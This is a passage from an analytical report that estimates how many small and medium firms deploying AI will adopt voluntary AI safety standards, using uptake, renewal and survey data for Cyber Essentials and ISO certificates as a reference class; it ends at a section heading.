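# Predicting whether firms that deploy AI will adopt voluntary safety standards

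## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law obliges a firm to follow, though a customer, funder or insurer may insist on it. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have issued several for the safe use of artificial intelligence. Many of the firms these standards need to reach are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their work or offer one to customers, usually built on someone else's model. Nobody knows how many deployers will adopt the standards, because they are too new to have much of a track record. The best evidence available is probably how small and medium-sized firms responded to security standards, some of which they have been able to adopt for two decades.

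### Deployers

Take an accountancy practice with 30 staff. That makes it a small firm on the usual scale (micro firms have under 10 employees, small firms 10 to 49, medium firms 50 to 249, large firms 250 or more). It pays a software supplier for access to a language model, connects the model to its client files, and uses the resulting assistant to answer clients' tax questions and draft their returns. The case is an ordinary one. ETSI, in *A world first* (2026), lists among the worked examples in its AI security guide a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential casework. (ETSI is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.)

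The model's maker controls how the model was trained and what it refuses to do. An accounting practice that uses the model controls nearly everything else, including which files the assistant can open, whether it can send an email or only draft one, and whether an accountant reads an answer before the client does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises small firms to do three things that no model maker can do for them: check how a supplier will use their data, give an AI application access only to what it strictly needs, and run their own tests instead of relying on the supplier's.

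Risk also depends on how the AI is used. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), an Australian government publication, contrasts using ChatGPT to draft marketing emails with using it to assess job applications, where the possible harm is very different. It also gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions in office hours while a member of staff watches, and becomes riskier once it runs all night, unwatched, on harder questions. The Centre holds the organisation that uses the AI ultimately accountable for how and where it does so. Who should do what after something goes wrong is less settled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

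Deployers are hard to count. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, analysed more than 8,500 free-text answers that American small firms gave in late 2024. One respondent complained that its bookkeeping software adds AI features that users cannot disable. An accountancy practice with that software deploys AI without having decided to, and it might well answer "no" if a survey asked whether it uses AI.

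Nearly 40% of those respondents said they used AI or planned to. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, published for the G7 by Canada's industry department, ISED, gives an official US figure of 3.4% for firms with 10 to 19 employees. Some of the gap arises because the survey counted plans as well as use and included businesses with no employees. The gap matters because a standard's uptake rate depends as much on the number of firms that deploy AI as on the number that adopt the standard. If 34 firms in every 10,000 held an AI certificate and all of them used AI, uptake would be 10% of deployers using the official figure and under 1% using the survey's.

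### Kinds of standard, and the four AI standards at issue

Certification means that an outside body checks a firm's answers, or audits the firm, and then states that it meets a standard. One example is Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for five basic security controls. A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risk and reviews itself. ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) are well-known examples, and a firm can pay an auditor to certify it against them or follow them without being certified. Guidance is published advice, normally without a certificate, and a firm can follow as much of it as it likes.

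ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, on 18 December 2023 under the title *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system*, and this edition is still current. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from Estonia's standards body, EVS, the standard follows the pattern of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 and applies to organisations of every size, including those that only manage third-party AI systems. European standards bodies have since adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001.

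NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary American guidance on managing the risks of AI to people, organisations and society. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. According to a note later added to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), one reason is that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026.

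American vocabulary has shifted too. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although existing documents can stay as they are, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The framework has kept its name so far, but future federal surveys may switch to the new term, and a small firm could easily answer a question about "SI" differently from the same question about "AI".

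The British entry is narrower, covering the security of AI systems and leaving aside most questions of fairness or accuracy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It has 13 principles and sorts organisations by role. *UK's new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by RPC, defines a "system operator" as an organisation that embeds or deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure, and a "data custodian" as one that controls permissions over the data the system uses. The accountancy practice is both, and if it adapts the model it becomes a "developer" as well. ETSI used the code as the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, which it released in January 2026. DSIT has promised to align the code with that standard, but its page for the code showed no update as of May 2026.

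Australia has already revised its guidance once. The government launched a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 with ten "guardrails". In October 2025 the National AI Centre condensed them into six practices in *Guidance for AI Adoption*: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. The government's website now lists them under *Essential AI practices*.

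Of these four, only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established route to certification. It requires a full management system, with audits and continual improvement, whereas Cyber Essentials requires five controls, so the growth of Cyber Essentials is a doubtful guide to how ISO/IEC 42001 will grow. ISO/IEC 27001 is a closer match. For the other three, the closest precedent is guidance on building software securely, which also came without certificates.

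### Four meanings of adoption

People use "adoption" to mean at least four things. A partner at the accountancy practice may have heard of the UK code. The practice may say on its website that it follows the code, which is self-declaration if no outsider has checked. It may be certified against some standard. Or it may actually do what the standard requires.

What a firm says about its compliance can differ greatly from what it does, even when nobody is lying. The UK code distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") and possibilities ("may"). According to Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a firm that chooses to comply must meet every "shall". One of these, as reproduced in ETO's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, is that an organisation's cyber security training shall include AI security content, tailored to staff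 members' roles and regularly reviewed. A 30-person practice that has never held such training does not comply, but if its partners have read the code and agree with it, they would very likely say in a survey that it does.

A firm can also meet one of these four without having met the ones before it. A cautious accounting firm that has an accountant check every AI draft is doing part of what the Australian guidance recommends, even if no one there has heard of it. Another firm's adoption might be symbolic, meaning that it holds a certificate but has let the practices behind it lapse or never started them.

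Each meaning also needs its own kind of evidence. Awareness and claims come from surveys, where respondents have some reason to exaggerate. Certificates come from registers, so they are the easiest of the four to count and to score a forecast against. Practice is what reduces harm, and observing it requires inspecting the firm.

A forecaster therefore has to name the meaning, along with the population and the date. "Small firms will adopt AI standards" cannot turn out true or false. "At least 2% of UK firms with 10 to 49 employees that use AI will hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 31 December 2028" can, provided that someone has also settled what counts as using AI. (The 2% is only there to show the form.)

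### Security standards as a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar cases turned out, and only then looks at the case in hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because people who plan a project often reason from its particulars and end up too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later made it a working procedure. The forecaster picks a set of past cases (the reference class), finds the spread of their outcomes, places the new case within that spread, and adjusts for specific differences only where there is evidence for them. Here, the forecaster would start with the share of small firms that adopted earlier voluntary standards, broken down by size band and year, and then consider how sensible the AI standards look on paper.

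Choosing the reference class takes most of the judgement. Security standards are a good candidate, partly because the partner who would decide on an AI standard is the one who decided on Cyber Essentials, or never got round to deciding. Much of the work is also the same. CSET describes protecting an AI system largely as an extension of basic cyber security, such as restricting who can reach it and separating it from other systems.

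The economic incentives are also similar. When the practice leaks client records or its AI assistant gives wrong tax advice, the clients bear much of the damage. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and firms tend to underspend on preventing it. A client choosing between two accountants also cannot tell which one secures its files properly or tests its AI, so neither can easily charge more for doing so. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with used cars, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so sellers of good cars withdraw. A certificate is one possible remedy, if buyers believe it.

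In *Cyber security codes of practice*, DSIT explains that it publishes a code when it judges that industry is not sufficiently addressing a significant risk. Voluntary codes therefore appear where firms have already shown that they will not act unprompted, which is a reason to expect low uptake at first in both security and AI.

The main objection is that AI may differ too much from traditional software for this evidence to transfer. When ETSI (2026) released its standard, it said AI posed a distinct security challenge that traditional software had not, and listed data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) among the new risks. The National AI Centre notes that AI systems can change their behaviour over time and are less predictable than ordinary software. If risk depends on how AI is used, it is harder to write a short list of controls that suits every firm, and each firm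 has more to work out for itself. All of this would make uptake lower than it has been for security standards.

Other differences have the opposite effect, or a different one. Some of the firms that Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues studied already use AI to write their policies and procedures, which make up much of what a management-system auditor examines. If AI makes these documents easier to produce without making the practices easier to carry out, certificates could spread faster than they did in security and be weaker evidence of what firms do.

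Only data can show whether security standards are a suitable reference class for AI standards. The test is to compare adoption of the two the same number of years after publication and within the same firm-size bands. The reference class is suitable if large firms lead small ones by a similar margin in both cases and the gap between awareness and certification is also similar. If not, the forecast needs an adjustment, and the size of the mismatch gives a rough first estimate of how large it should be.

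### How procurement, subsidy and insurance change the decision

A small firm's choice comes down to a comparison. Let C be the yearly cost of meeting a standard, including fees and staff time. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a serious incident without the standard and p₁ the chance with it, and let L be what an incident would cost the firm itself. Add M for profit from customers who insist on the standard, D for any discount on insurance, and G for any grant. The firm gains from adopting if

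(p₀ − p₁) × L + M + D + G > C.

That line does not include the harm to clients, which is an externality. Firm size also matters. ISED observes that small companies often cannot spread the costs of AI over a large volume of sales. The same should hold for standards, since an AI policy takes about as long to write for 30 people as for 300.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the standard costs the accountancy practice £4,000 a year and cuts the chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. An incident would cost the practice £60,000 and its clients £150,000, so the standard saves an expected £1,200 a year for the practice and £3,000 for its clients. The combined saving of £4,200 is slightly more than the standard costs, but the practice still loses £2,800 a year. In the table below, the grant reduces the cost of the standard.

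| Situation | Yearly gain to the practice | Yearly cost to the practice | Does adopting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | £1,200 | £4,000 | No |
| A client worth £4,000 a year in profit requires the standard | £5,200 | £4,000 | Yes |
| A grant covers half the cost | £1,200 | £2,000 | No |
| The insurer takes 10% off a £2,500 premium | £1,450 | £4,000 | No |

Different numbers would give different answers; a grant for three-quarters of the cost would be enough here. The way each driver works carries over to real cases. A procurement rule puts a whole contract at stake, so it can outweigh everything else, but only for firms that sell to that buyer. A subsidy reaches more firms and lasts until the money runs out. For example, the British government announced £90 million in 2026 for cyber resilience, focused on small and medium-sized firms and priority sectors. DSIT (2026) expects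 the money to support Cyber Essentials and wider use of the codes of practice.

Insurance can encourage or discourage adoption. Firms have more reason to adopt a standard if insurers offer a discount for it or refuse to cover firms without it. Cover with no conditions reduces that incentive. If the practice would pay only the first £5,000 of any loss, for example, its expected saving from the standard drops from £1,200 a year to £100.

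The drivers also differ in which kind of adoption they encourage. Suppose £800 of the £4,000 goes on obtaining the certificate and £3,200 on carrying out the practices. If a client asks only to see the certificate, the £800 is well worth spending, but the £3,200 still gives the firm only £1,200 of protection. Unless the assessor would notice, the firm profits most by getting the certificate and skipping the practices.

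## Cyber Essentials: uptake by size of firm, growth and renewal

Cyber Essentials is one of the few voluntary standards with a usable count of the firms that adopted it. The British government publishes the number of certificates every quarter, split by size of firm, and rougher figures go back to the scheme's first month. These figures are probably an optimistic guide to the uptake of AI management systems, which require more of a firm.

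### How the scheme works

The government launched Cyber Essentials on 5 June 2014. To pass, a firm needs firewalls, securely configured devices, limits on who can use which account, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. These controls address common attacks by people with little technical skill, but not sustained attacks aimed at a particular firm.

A firm seeking Cyber Essentials certification answers an online questionnaire. A director, the owner or someone equivalent must approve the answers before the firm can get a certificate, according to ERGOS's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026), which reproduces the April 2026 questions. An assessor from one of several hundred licensed certification bodies then reviews the answers. A review on paper is more likely to catch a weak control that the firm admits to than one it hides. For Cyber Essentials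 Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Either certificate lasts 12 months. IASME, the company that has run the scheme alone since 2020, updates the requirements with the National Cyber Security Centre. Their biggest revision, in January 2022, changed the rules on cloud services, home working and multi-factor authentication.

Much of what is known about certified firms comes from two government-commissioned evaluations. Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023) surveyed 528 certificate holders and 47 organisations that had let their certificates lapse, in January and February 2023. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 532 holders, 74 lapsed holders and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate, in the last three months of 2023. Neither sample of holders is random, because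 certification bodies forwarded the survey link to their own clients, and nobody knows how many bodies did so.

Certificate holders in the 2023 survey estimated the total cost of getting certified, including the assessment fee, the work needed to qualify and any new equipment. The averages were £1,894 for micro firms, £4,741 for small ones, £6,267 for medium ones and £31,459 for large ones. That is at least £210 per employee in a micro firm and at most £126 in a large one, which fits the earlier point that small firms cannot spread the cost. The £4,000 a year assumed for the accountancy practice looks about right for a first certificate but is probably too high for a renewal, when the firm already has the equipment.

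### Growth since 2014

Uptake was slow at first. Certification bodies issued 10 certificates in June 2014 and had issued 405 by the end of February 2015, 72 of them at Plus level, according to *Cyber Essentials Scheme Certifications* (2015), a government answer to a freedom-of-information request. They were still issuing fewer than 500 a month in January 2017, according to Pye Tait Consulting's 2023 evaluation. A full year at that rate would have covered less than 0.5% of firms with employees.

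The scheme was then two years and seven months old. ISO/IEC 42001 will be three years old in December 2026, so the early years of Cyber Essentials are the most relevant to AI standards, but they also have the least data.

| Period | Age of scheme at the end | Standard certificates | Share of 1.42 million firms with employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to February 2015 | 9 months | 333 | 0.02% |
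| Calendar year 2022 | 8½ years | 24,300 | 1.7% |
| Year to June 2024 | 10 years | 32,933 | 2.3% |
| Year to June 2025 | 11 years | 38,583 | 2.7% |
| Year to June 2026 | 12 years | 46,245 | 3.3% |

(The last column uses the latest business population throughout, so the older shares are approximate.)

From 2022 to the year ending June 2026, the number of certificates grew by an average of about 20% a year. Growth was 17% in the year to June 2025 and just under 20% in the year after.

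The counts since 2023 come from DSIT's quarterly *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024), for which IASME supplies the data. CyberSmart, a British company that sells Cyber Essentials certification, calculated the uptake rates in its *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). GOV.UK gives a higher total for the latest year, 61,430, because the government adds the two levels together. Every Plus holder must first hold a standard certificate, so that sum counts 15,185 certificates twice.

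CyberSmart's counts agree reasonably well with a separate figure, though the rates need more careful interpretation. IASME's internal records, cited in Pye Tait Consulting's 2024 evaluation, contained 31,294 certified organisations in the year to February 2024. CyberSmart's quarterly counts add up to 32,933 for the year to June 2024, which is about what four more months of growth would produce.

### Uptake by size of firm

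| Size band | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Firms | Uptake | Uptake two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 16,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Small | 16,237 | 220,085 | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Medium | 9,151 | 38,435 | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Large | 4,302 | 8,335 | 51.6% | 40.4% |

On these figures, a large firm is seven times as likely as a small one to hold a certificate, and about 36 times as likely as a micro firm. The ratio between large and small firms has hardly changed since 2022-23, when IASME's figures were 30.8% for large firms and 3.8% for small ones, or eight to one.

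Whether small firms are catching up depends on the measure. Over two years, the share of firms with a certificate rose by 11 percentage points among large firms and by two among small ones, but the number of certificates grew faster among small firms (by 42%, against 28%). The odds, meaning the share of firms with a certificate divided by the share without, are a better measure. They rose by about 45% among micro, small and medium firms, and by 57% among large ones. This suggests that firms of different sizes are following similar adoption curves from very different starting points, so a forecaster with a good estimate for one size band could extend it to the others. However, two years of data is limited evidence for this.

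All four rates are probably too high. CyberSmart divides by the number of private businesses that have employees, but universities, councils, charities and people who work alone can also hold certificates. The four bands add up to exactly 46,245, so nobody removed those holders from the count. In the 2024 evaluation, 85% of current holders were private businesses. If the same share applies to CyberSmart's count, overall uptake falls from 3.3% to 2.8%.

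The large band may be overstated the most, since universities and councils tend to be large. Corporate groups add to the overstatement, because IASME's *CE 2026 Danzell Question Set* tells applicants to name only one legal entity on the certificate, and CyberSmart notes that a large organisation may hold several certificates for different networks. The 51.6% is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

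The choice of denominator matters even more for micro firms. The 2024 evaluation puts their uptake at 0.2% in 2022-23, based on 5.4 million micro firms, most of which have no employees. Dividing the same number of certificates by CyberSmart's count of 1.15 million gives about 0.8%, four times as much. A forecast for "micro firms" can therefore be wrong by a factor of four even if it predicts firms' behaviour correctly.

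### Renewal

CyberSmart estimates the renewal rate by dividing the number of recertifications in a quarter by the number of all certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier. Over eight quarters, the estimate has ranged from 84.8% to 90.1%, with the lowest value in the latest quarter, April to June 2026. Nobody tracks individual firms, and one that renews a few weeks late can be counted in the next quarter. Annual totals remove some of this noise. In the year to June 2026, there were 33,745 recertifications, or 87.5% of the 38,583 certificates issued in the previous year. The rate for the year to June 2025 was 88.0%.

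Renewal and recruitment together determine where the total is heading. If r is the renewal rate and N the number of new certificates in a year, then

certificates next year = r × certificates this year + N.

If the renewal rate (r) and the number of new certificates each year (N) stay fixed, the total levels off at N ÷ (1 − r). There were about 12,400 new certificates in the year to June 2026, so at 87.5% renewal the total would settle near 99,000, or 7% of firms with employees. That share would be 5.8% at 85% renewal and 8.7% at 90%. The eventual total is therefore half as large again at 90% renewal as at 85%, yet a five-point difference in renewal is easy to miss in quarterly data.

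N rose from 8,690 in the year to June 2024 to 9,595 the next year and 12,402 the year after, so the recent acceleration came from new entrants rather than better retention. The jump began in the summer of 2025, soon after well-publicised attacks on British retailers. The timing may be a coincidence, though organisations in government interviews that autumn mentioned large attacks in the news without prompting.

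New entrants also seem to be the most likely to leave. Among lapsed holders, 45% in the 2023 evaluation and 53% in the 2024 one had held the certificate for only one year, yet first-time certificates are only about 27% of the total. If half of all losses fall on that 27%, roughly 23% of first-time holders drop out at their first renewal, compared with 9% of other holders at later renewals. The samples are far too small for these figures to be precise. But if they are even roughly right, the large intake of 2025-26 will lower the renewal rate a little in 2026-27, and any new scheme will probably have worse retention than Cyber Essentials has now, because nearly all its members will be first-timers.

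### What firms say when someone asks them

The other main source on uptake is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Between August and December 2025, Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 British businesses, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers by size, sector and region. The survey excluded sole traders and firms with no computers or online presence. Interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security in each firm, who in a micro firm is usually a senior manager or the owner.

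Of these businesses, 5% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials. That is fairly close to the certificate count, but the two differ once the firms are split by size.

| Size band | Survey, autumn 2024 | Certificates, year to December 2024 | Survey, autumn 2025 | Certificates, year to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 5.7% | 12% | 6.7% |
| Large | 21% | 43.6% | 35% | 48.0% |
| All firms | 3% | 2.5% | 5% | 3.0% |

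Against the later certificate figures for June 2026, the gaps are 12% to 7.4% for small firms and 35% to 51.6% for large ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The sample contained 507 small firms, which gives a margin of error of about three points at this level, and 155 large ones, which gives about eight. (DSIT has promised to print more such ranges in future, after the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*.)

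The wording of the survey question probably explains much of the difference for small firms. DSIT asked whether organisations recalled adhering to the standard, and a firm that follows the five controls without a certificate could truthfully say yes. Others may have let a certificate lapse, or be thinking of one that their IT supplier holds. 18% of respondents did not know whether their organisation adhered to Cyber Essentials, its Plus level or ISO 27001, and some of those who answered were presumably guessing.

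For large firms, the errors go in the opposite direction. The certificate count is too high because some groups hold several certificates and because it includes public bodies. The survey figure may be too low because the person answering for a large company may not know what every subsidiary holds. The true share of large firms with a certificate is probably between the two figures, but there is little basis for saying where.

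The survey estimates also fluctuate much more than the count of certificates. In one year, the survey's estimate of uptake among small firms more than doubled, while the number of certificates relative to firms rose by 18%.

This matters for AI standards because surveys are often the only evidence on them and true uptake is still very low. If the certificate count is right for small firms and every certified firm reports its certificate, about 5.7% of uncertified firms must have claimed one to produce the 12%. Now suppose that 0.5% of small firms hold some AI certificate and the rest make false claims at the same rate. A survey would put uptake at about 6%, twelve times the true figure. When a certificate is this rare, most survey claims to hold it would be false, so a forecast of certified firms should start from certificate counts wherever they exist.

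In the same survey, 17% of businesses said they had heard of Cyber Essentials when the interviewer named it: 14% of micro firms, 25% of small, 56% of medium and 64% of large. These figures may be too high, because prompting encourages people to say yes. Pye Tait Consulting's 2023 evaluation cites a Vodafone poll of more than 400 small and medium-sized firms in which 28% said they knew of Cyber Essentials, but a larger share claimed to have heard of a security product that does not exist.

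If the awareness figures are accurate, there is one certificate for every 11 micro firms that know of the scheme, one for every four small firms, and three for every four large firms. Lack of awareness is therefore only part of the reason small firms do not certify. Awareness was 16% in the 2022 edition of the survey and barely changed over the period of fastest growth, when the yearly number of certificates rose by 74% between 2022 and 2025. Most of the growth seems to have come from firms that already knew about the scheme or would have learned of it anyway from a customer.

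More firms report having the scheme's controls than are certified. In the 2025/26 survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, eight times the share that were certified. The figure was 51% for medium firms and 70% for large ones. These are optimistic estimates of how many would pass, because DSIT relies on firms' own answers to five questions and nobody checks them. The questions cover firewalls, device security, restricted administrator rights, up-to-date malware protection and a policy of applying updates within 14 days. When Pye Tait Consulting asked organisations that had never been certified, only 12% said they knew they met all the scheme's controls, even though the researchers had weighted that sample towards larger organisations.

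The share of businesses with all five controls has not risen along with the number of certificates. It was 29% in 2020/21, 21% in 2024/25 and 24% in 2025/26. One possible reason is that certificates go mostly to firms that were already careful. In the 2024 evaluation, certificate holders rated how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. People tend to overrate themselves on such questions, and some interviewees said the process had exposed weaknesses they had missed. Still, a forecaster should not assume that each new certificate adds a firm with good security, and the same caution will apply to AI.

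### Why firms certify

Each applicant for a standard certificate gives a reason. CyberSmart's figures allow a comparison over two years.

| Reason on the application | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 31.0% | 39.7% |
| To improve security generally | 34.1% | 29.8% |
| A commercial contract requires it | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| A government contract requires it | 13.2% | 11.5% |
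| A regulator requires it | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| An insurer requires it | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| A grant requires it | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Other | 3.2% | 1.4% |

In the latest year, outside parties required about 29% of certificates, and firms nominally chose to get the other 71%. Government contracts, some of which have required the certificate since 2014, account for only about one in nine certificates. Customer confidence accounts for 61% of the growth in certificates over the two years.

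The evaluations, by contrast, suggest that about half of holders first certified mainly because a contract or customer required it. In the 2024 evaluation, 604 current and lapsed holders gave their main reason for first certifying. A contractual requirement was the most common, at 35%, and another 17% named a customer's requirement, for a total of 52%. Reassuring customers was the main reason for 19% and improving security for 16%. The 2023 results were similar, with 34% naming a public-sector contract, 7% a private-sector contract and 12% a customer's requirement, for a total of 53%.

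Both sets of figures can be true, mainly because they cover different decisions. The evaluations asked about the first certificate, whereas applicants give a reason every year and 73% of certificates are renewals. A firm that certified in 2019 to win a tender may well tick "improve our security" at its sixth renewal, when the contract has ended or certifying has become routine. If 52% of first-time applicants act on an outside demand, about 21% of renewing firms would have to do the same to produce the overall 29%.

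The answer options explain more of the gap. The application form used to include "required by a customer", but almost nobody has given that reason since early 2024, and CyberSmart infers that the options changed. An applicant whose biggest client has asked for the certificate, without writing it into a contract, now has to choose another reason, most likely "to give customers confidence". CyberSmart thinks the voluntary share probably overstates how much demand is unprompted.

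The evaluation samples may also lean towards firms that face contract requirements. About a third of respondents in 2023-24 worked in information and communication, while IT firms held 12% of certificates by IASME's figures, though the categories may not match exactly. Government requirements cover certain technical services, so these firms would face them more often than most. The sample also includes few recent entrants. Only 6% of current holders said they had been certified for one year, although first-time certificates were more than a quarter of the total. The survey is therefore better evidence of why firms joined some years ago than of why they join now.

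A forecast of new adopters should use the figure for first certificates, with perhaps half of those firms certifying because someone else demands it. The application data are a better guide to why firms stay certified. Neither source measures how many firms would certify if nobody asked them to, because a firm that certifies to reassure customers may be anticipating their demand.

Outside pressure seems to matter most for the smallest firms. In the 2024 evaluation, 9% of micro firms first certified mainly to improve their own security, compared with 19% or 20% in the other size bands. The earlier evaluation included a telephone survey of 74 organisations that had never certified. When asked what would lead them to certify, 58% named a contract they wanted to work on and 47% named a customer's requirement.

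### Why firms lapse

Evidence on why organisations let their certification lapse is weak. The 2023 evaluation covered 47 lapsed holders and advises extreme caution with the results. The most common reasons were that the changing controls were too difficult to keep up with (28%, or about 13 respondents), that the certificate was too expensive (23%) and that it took too much time (19%). Large organisations tended to mention the changing controls, while small and micro ones tended to mention cost and time. One micro business said that three providers had each quoted nearly £2,000 for recertification, and that it could find no matching benefit in its accounts.

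The survey's timing probably made the first of these reasons more common than usual. It took place a year after the big revision of January 2022, just as the organisers were announcing another. Even so, AI standards could face the same problem, since they may need revising at least as often. Frequent updates better protect the firms that keep up, but they also give other firms a reason to leave.

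Micro firms appear to leave more often. In the 2024 evaluation, 18% of the micro organisations in the sample of current and lapsed holders had lapsed, about twice the share among larger ones. People in government and industry whom the researchers interviewed in 2023 also suggested that some firms lapse because they no longer need the certificate for a contract. For these firms, the profit from the customer who insisted on certification (M) has gone, but the cost of renewing (C) remains. A buyer's demand can lead a firm to certify when it never would have on its own, but the firm may keep renewing only while the buyer still requires it.

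## Management-system standards: how ISO certificates spread

ISO 9001, the oldest of the well-known management-system standards, dates from 1987, so these standards have a much longer record than Cyber Essentials. The record is also messier, because the worldwide count of certificates can change by hundreds of thousands when one country stops reporting, and it isn't broken down by firm size. Research on which firms get certified and what they do afterwards is more useful than the totals.

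### What a firm has to do

Suppose the 30-person accountancy practice wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It first decides which offices, systems and activities the certificate will cover. This scope could be the whole practice or only the system that holds client files. The partners then list the risks to information within the scope, judge how likely and serious each one is, and choose controls. The 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls, and the practice must record which ones it applies and justify leaving out the rest. Two firms with the same certificate can therefore have quite different security, whereas every Cyber Essentials holder must meet the same five controls.

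Next, the practice runs the system long enough to produce records, carries out an internal audit, and has the partners review the results. An outside certification body then sends auditors, who first check the documents and later test whether staff follow them. The practice has to deal with any serious failures before it gets a certificate. After that, according to EPCC (2025), the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, there is a full audit every three years and a lighter surveillance audit in each year between. EPCC's own 2025 audits, for three standards, took two weeks.

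Certification bodies issue ISO certificates, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess the certification bodies. The standards organisation ISO does not issue certificates or control the bodies that do.

Audit rules give a rough idea of the cost. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, the rulebook for bodies that certify information security systems, starts the first audit at 8.5 auditor days for a firm of 26 to 45 people and 15 days for one of 276 to 425. Auditors can adjust both figures for complexity. A surveillance audit normally takes about a third as long, so the practice, starting from 8.5 days, would pay for roughly 14 days over three years. Assuming £1,000 a day, that is about £4,700 a year, excluding staff time, consultants and equipment. Small firms estimate that getting Cyber Essentials costs about the same amount in total.

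The audit burden is also relatively heavier for small firms. On these figures, a 30-person firm needs nearly six times as much initial audit time per employee as a 300-person firm.

### Counting certificates

The ISO Survey counts valid certificates at the end of each year. The 2024 figures below come from *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary by the certification company GlobalSTD, and the 2016 figures come from ISO (2017).

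| Standard | First published | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1987 | 1,106,356 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 822,267 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 1996 | 346,189 | 300,410 | 676,232 | 295,213 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 2005 | 33,290 | 47,291 | 96,709 | 63,350 |

(The last figure assumes that the largest national total for ISO/IEC 27001, 33,359, is China's.)

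Very little of the reported 76% rise in ISO 9001 certificates in 2024 was real growth. Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that China reported no certificates for 2023, which cut that year's worldwide total by about a third. China had 651,851 certificates in the 2024 count, slightly more than the whole increase of 636,140. The same thing happened with ISO 14001.

China had about 552,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2022, according to Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024), but the worldwide total fell by only 427,000 the next year. It seems more likely that some Chinese certificates stayed in the 2023 count, perhaps through foreign certification bodies, than that the rest of the world added 125,000 certificates in one year. If so, ISO 9001 grew a little outside China in 2024, although the table implies that it shrank by 2%.

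The reporting rules changed over the same period. Certification bodies used to report to the survey voluntarily. In October 2023 the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, issued a rule requiring them to upload their certificates to a single database. They added more than 1.4 million in the following 12 months (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). Enforcement varies by country. UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch account* (2024) set British certification bodies a deadline of 26 October 2024. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule and warns that uploading may breach accreditation law (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). Germany still had 45,983 ISO 9001 certificates in the 2024 count, so its certification bodies had not dropped out.

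The counts for earlier years also have breaks. ISO (2014) warned that some certification bodies took part in one year's survey and not in the next. Mesopartner, a consultancy, lists seven countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, where important certification bodies were missing from the 2019 survey. It also describes past confusion between certificates and sites. One certificate can cover several sites, and in 2024 there were 1.6 sites for every ISO 9001 certificate. Counting certificates in a single country, as Szafraniec (2025) did for six standards in Poland from 2018 to 2023, avoids China's gap, but the count can still change when certification bodies join or leave the survey.

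Growth rates are most reliable when they compare years in which China reported. ISO counted 1,265,216 ISO 9001 certificates and 71,549 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2022. From then to 2024, ISO 9001 grew by about 8% a year and ISO/IEC 27001 by 16%, close to the recent growth of Cyber Essentials. The latest survey, *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by IAF's successor, Global ACI, counted 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001 at the end of 2025. Both rose by 9.3% in a year. Two standards of different ages growing at the same rate suggests a shared cause, such as fuller reporting or firms buying both certificates together, though it could be chance.

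### Long plateaus, and many standards that stay small

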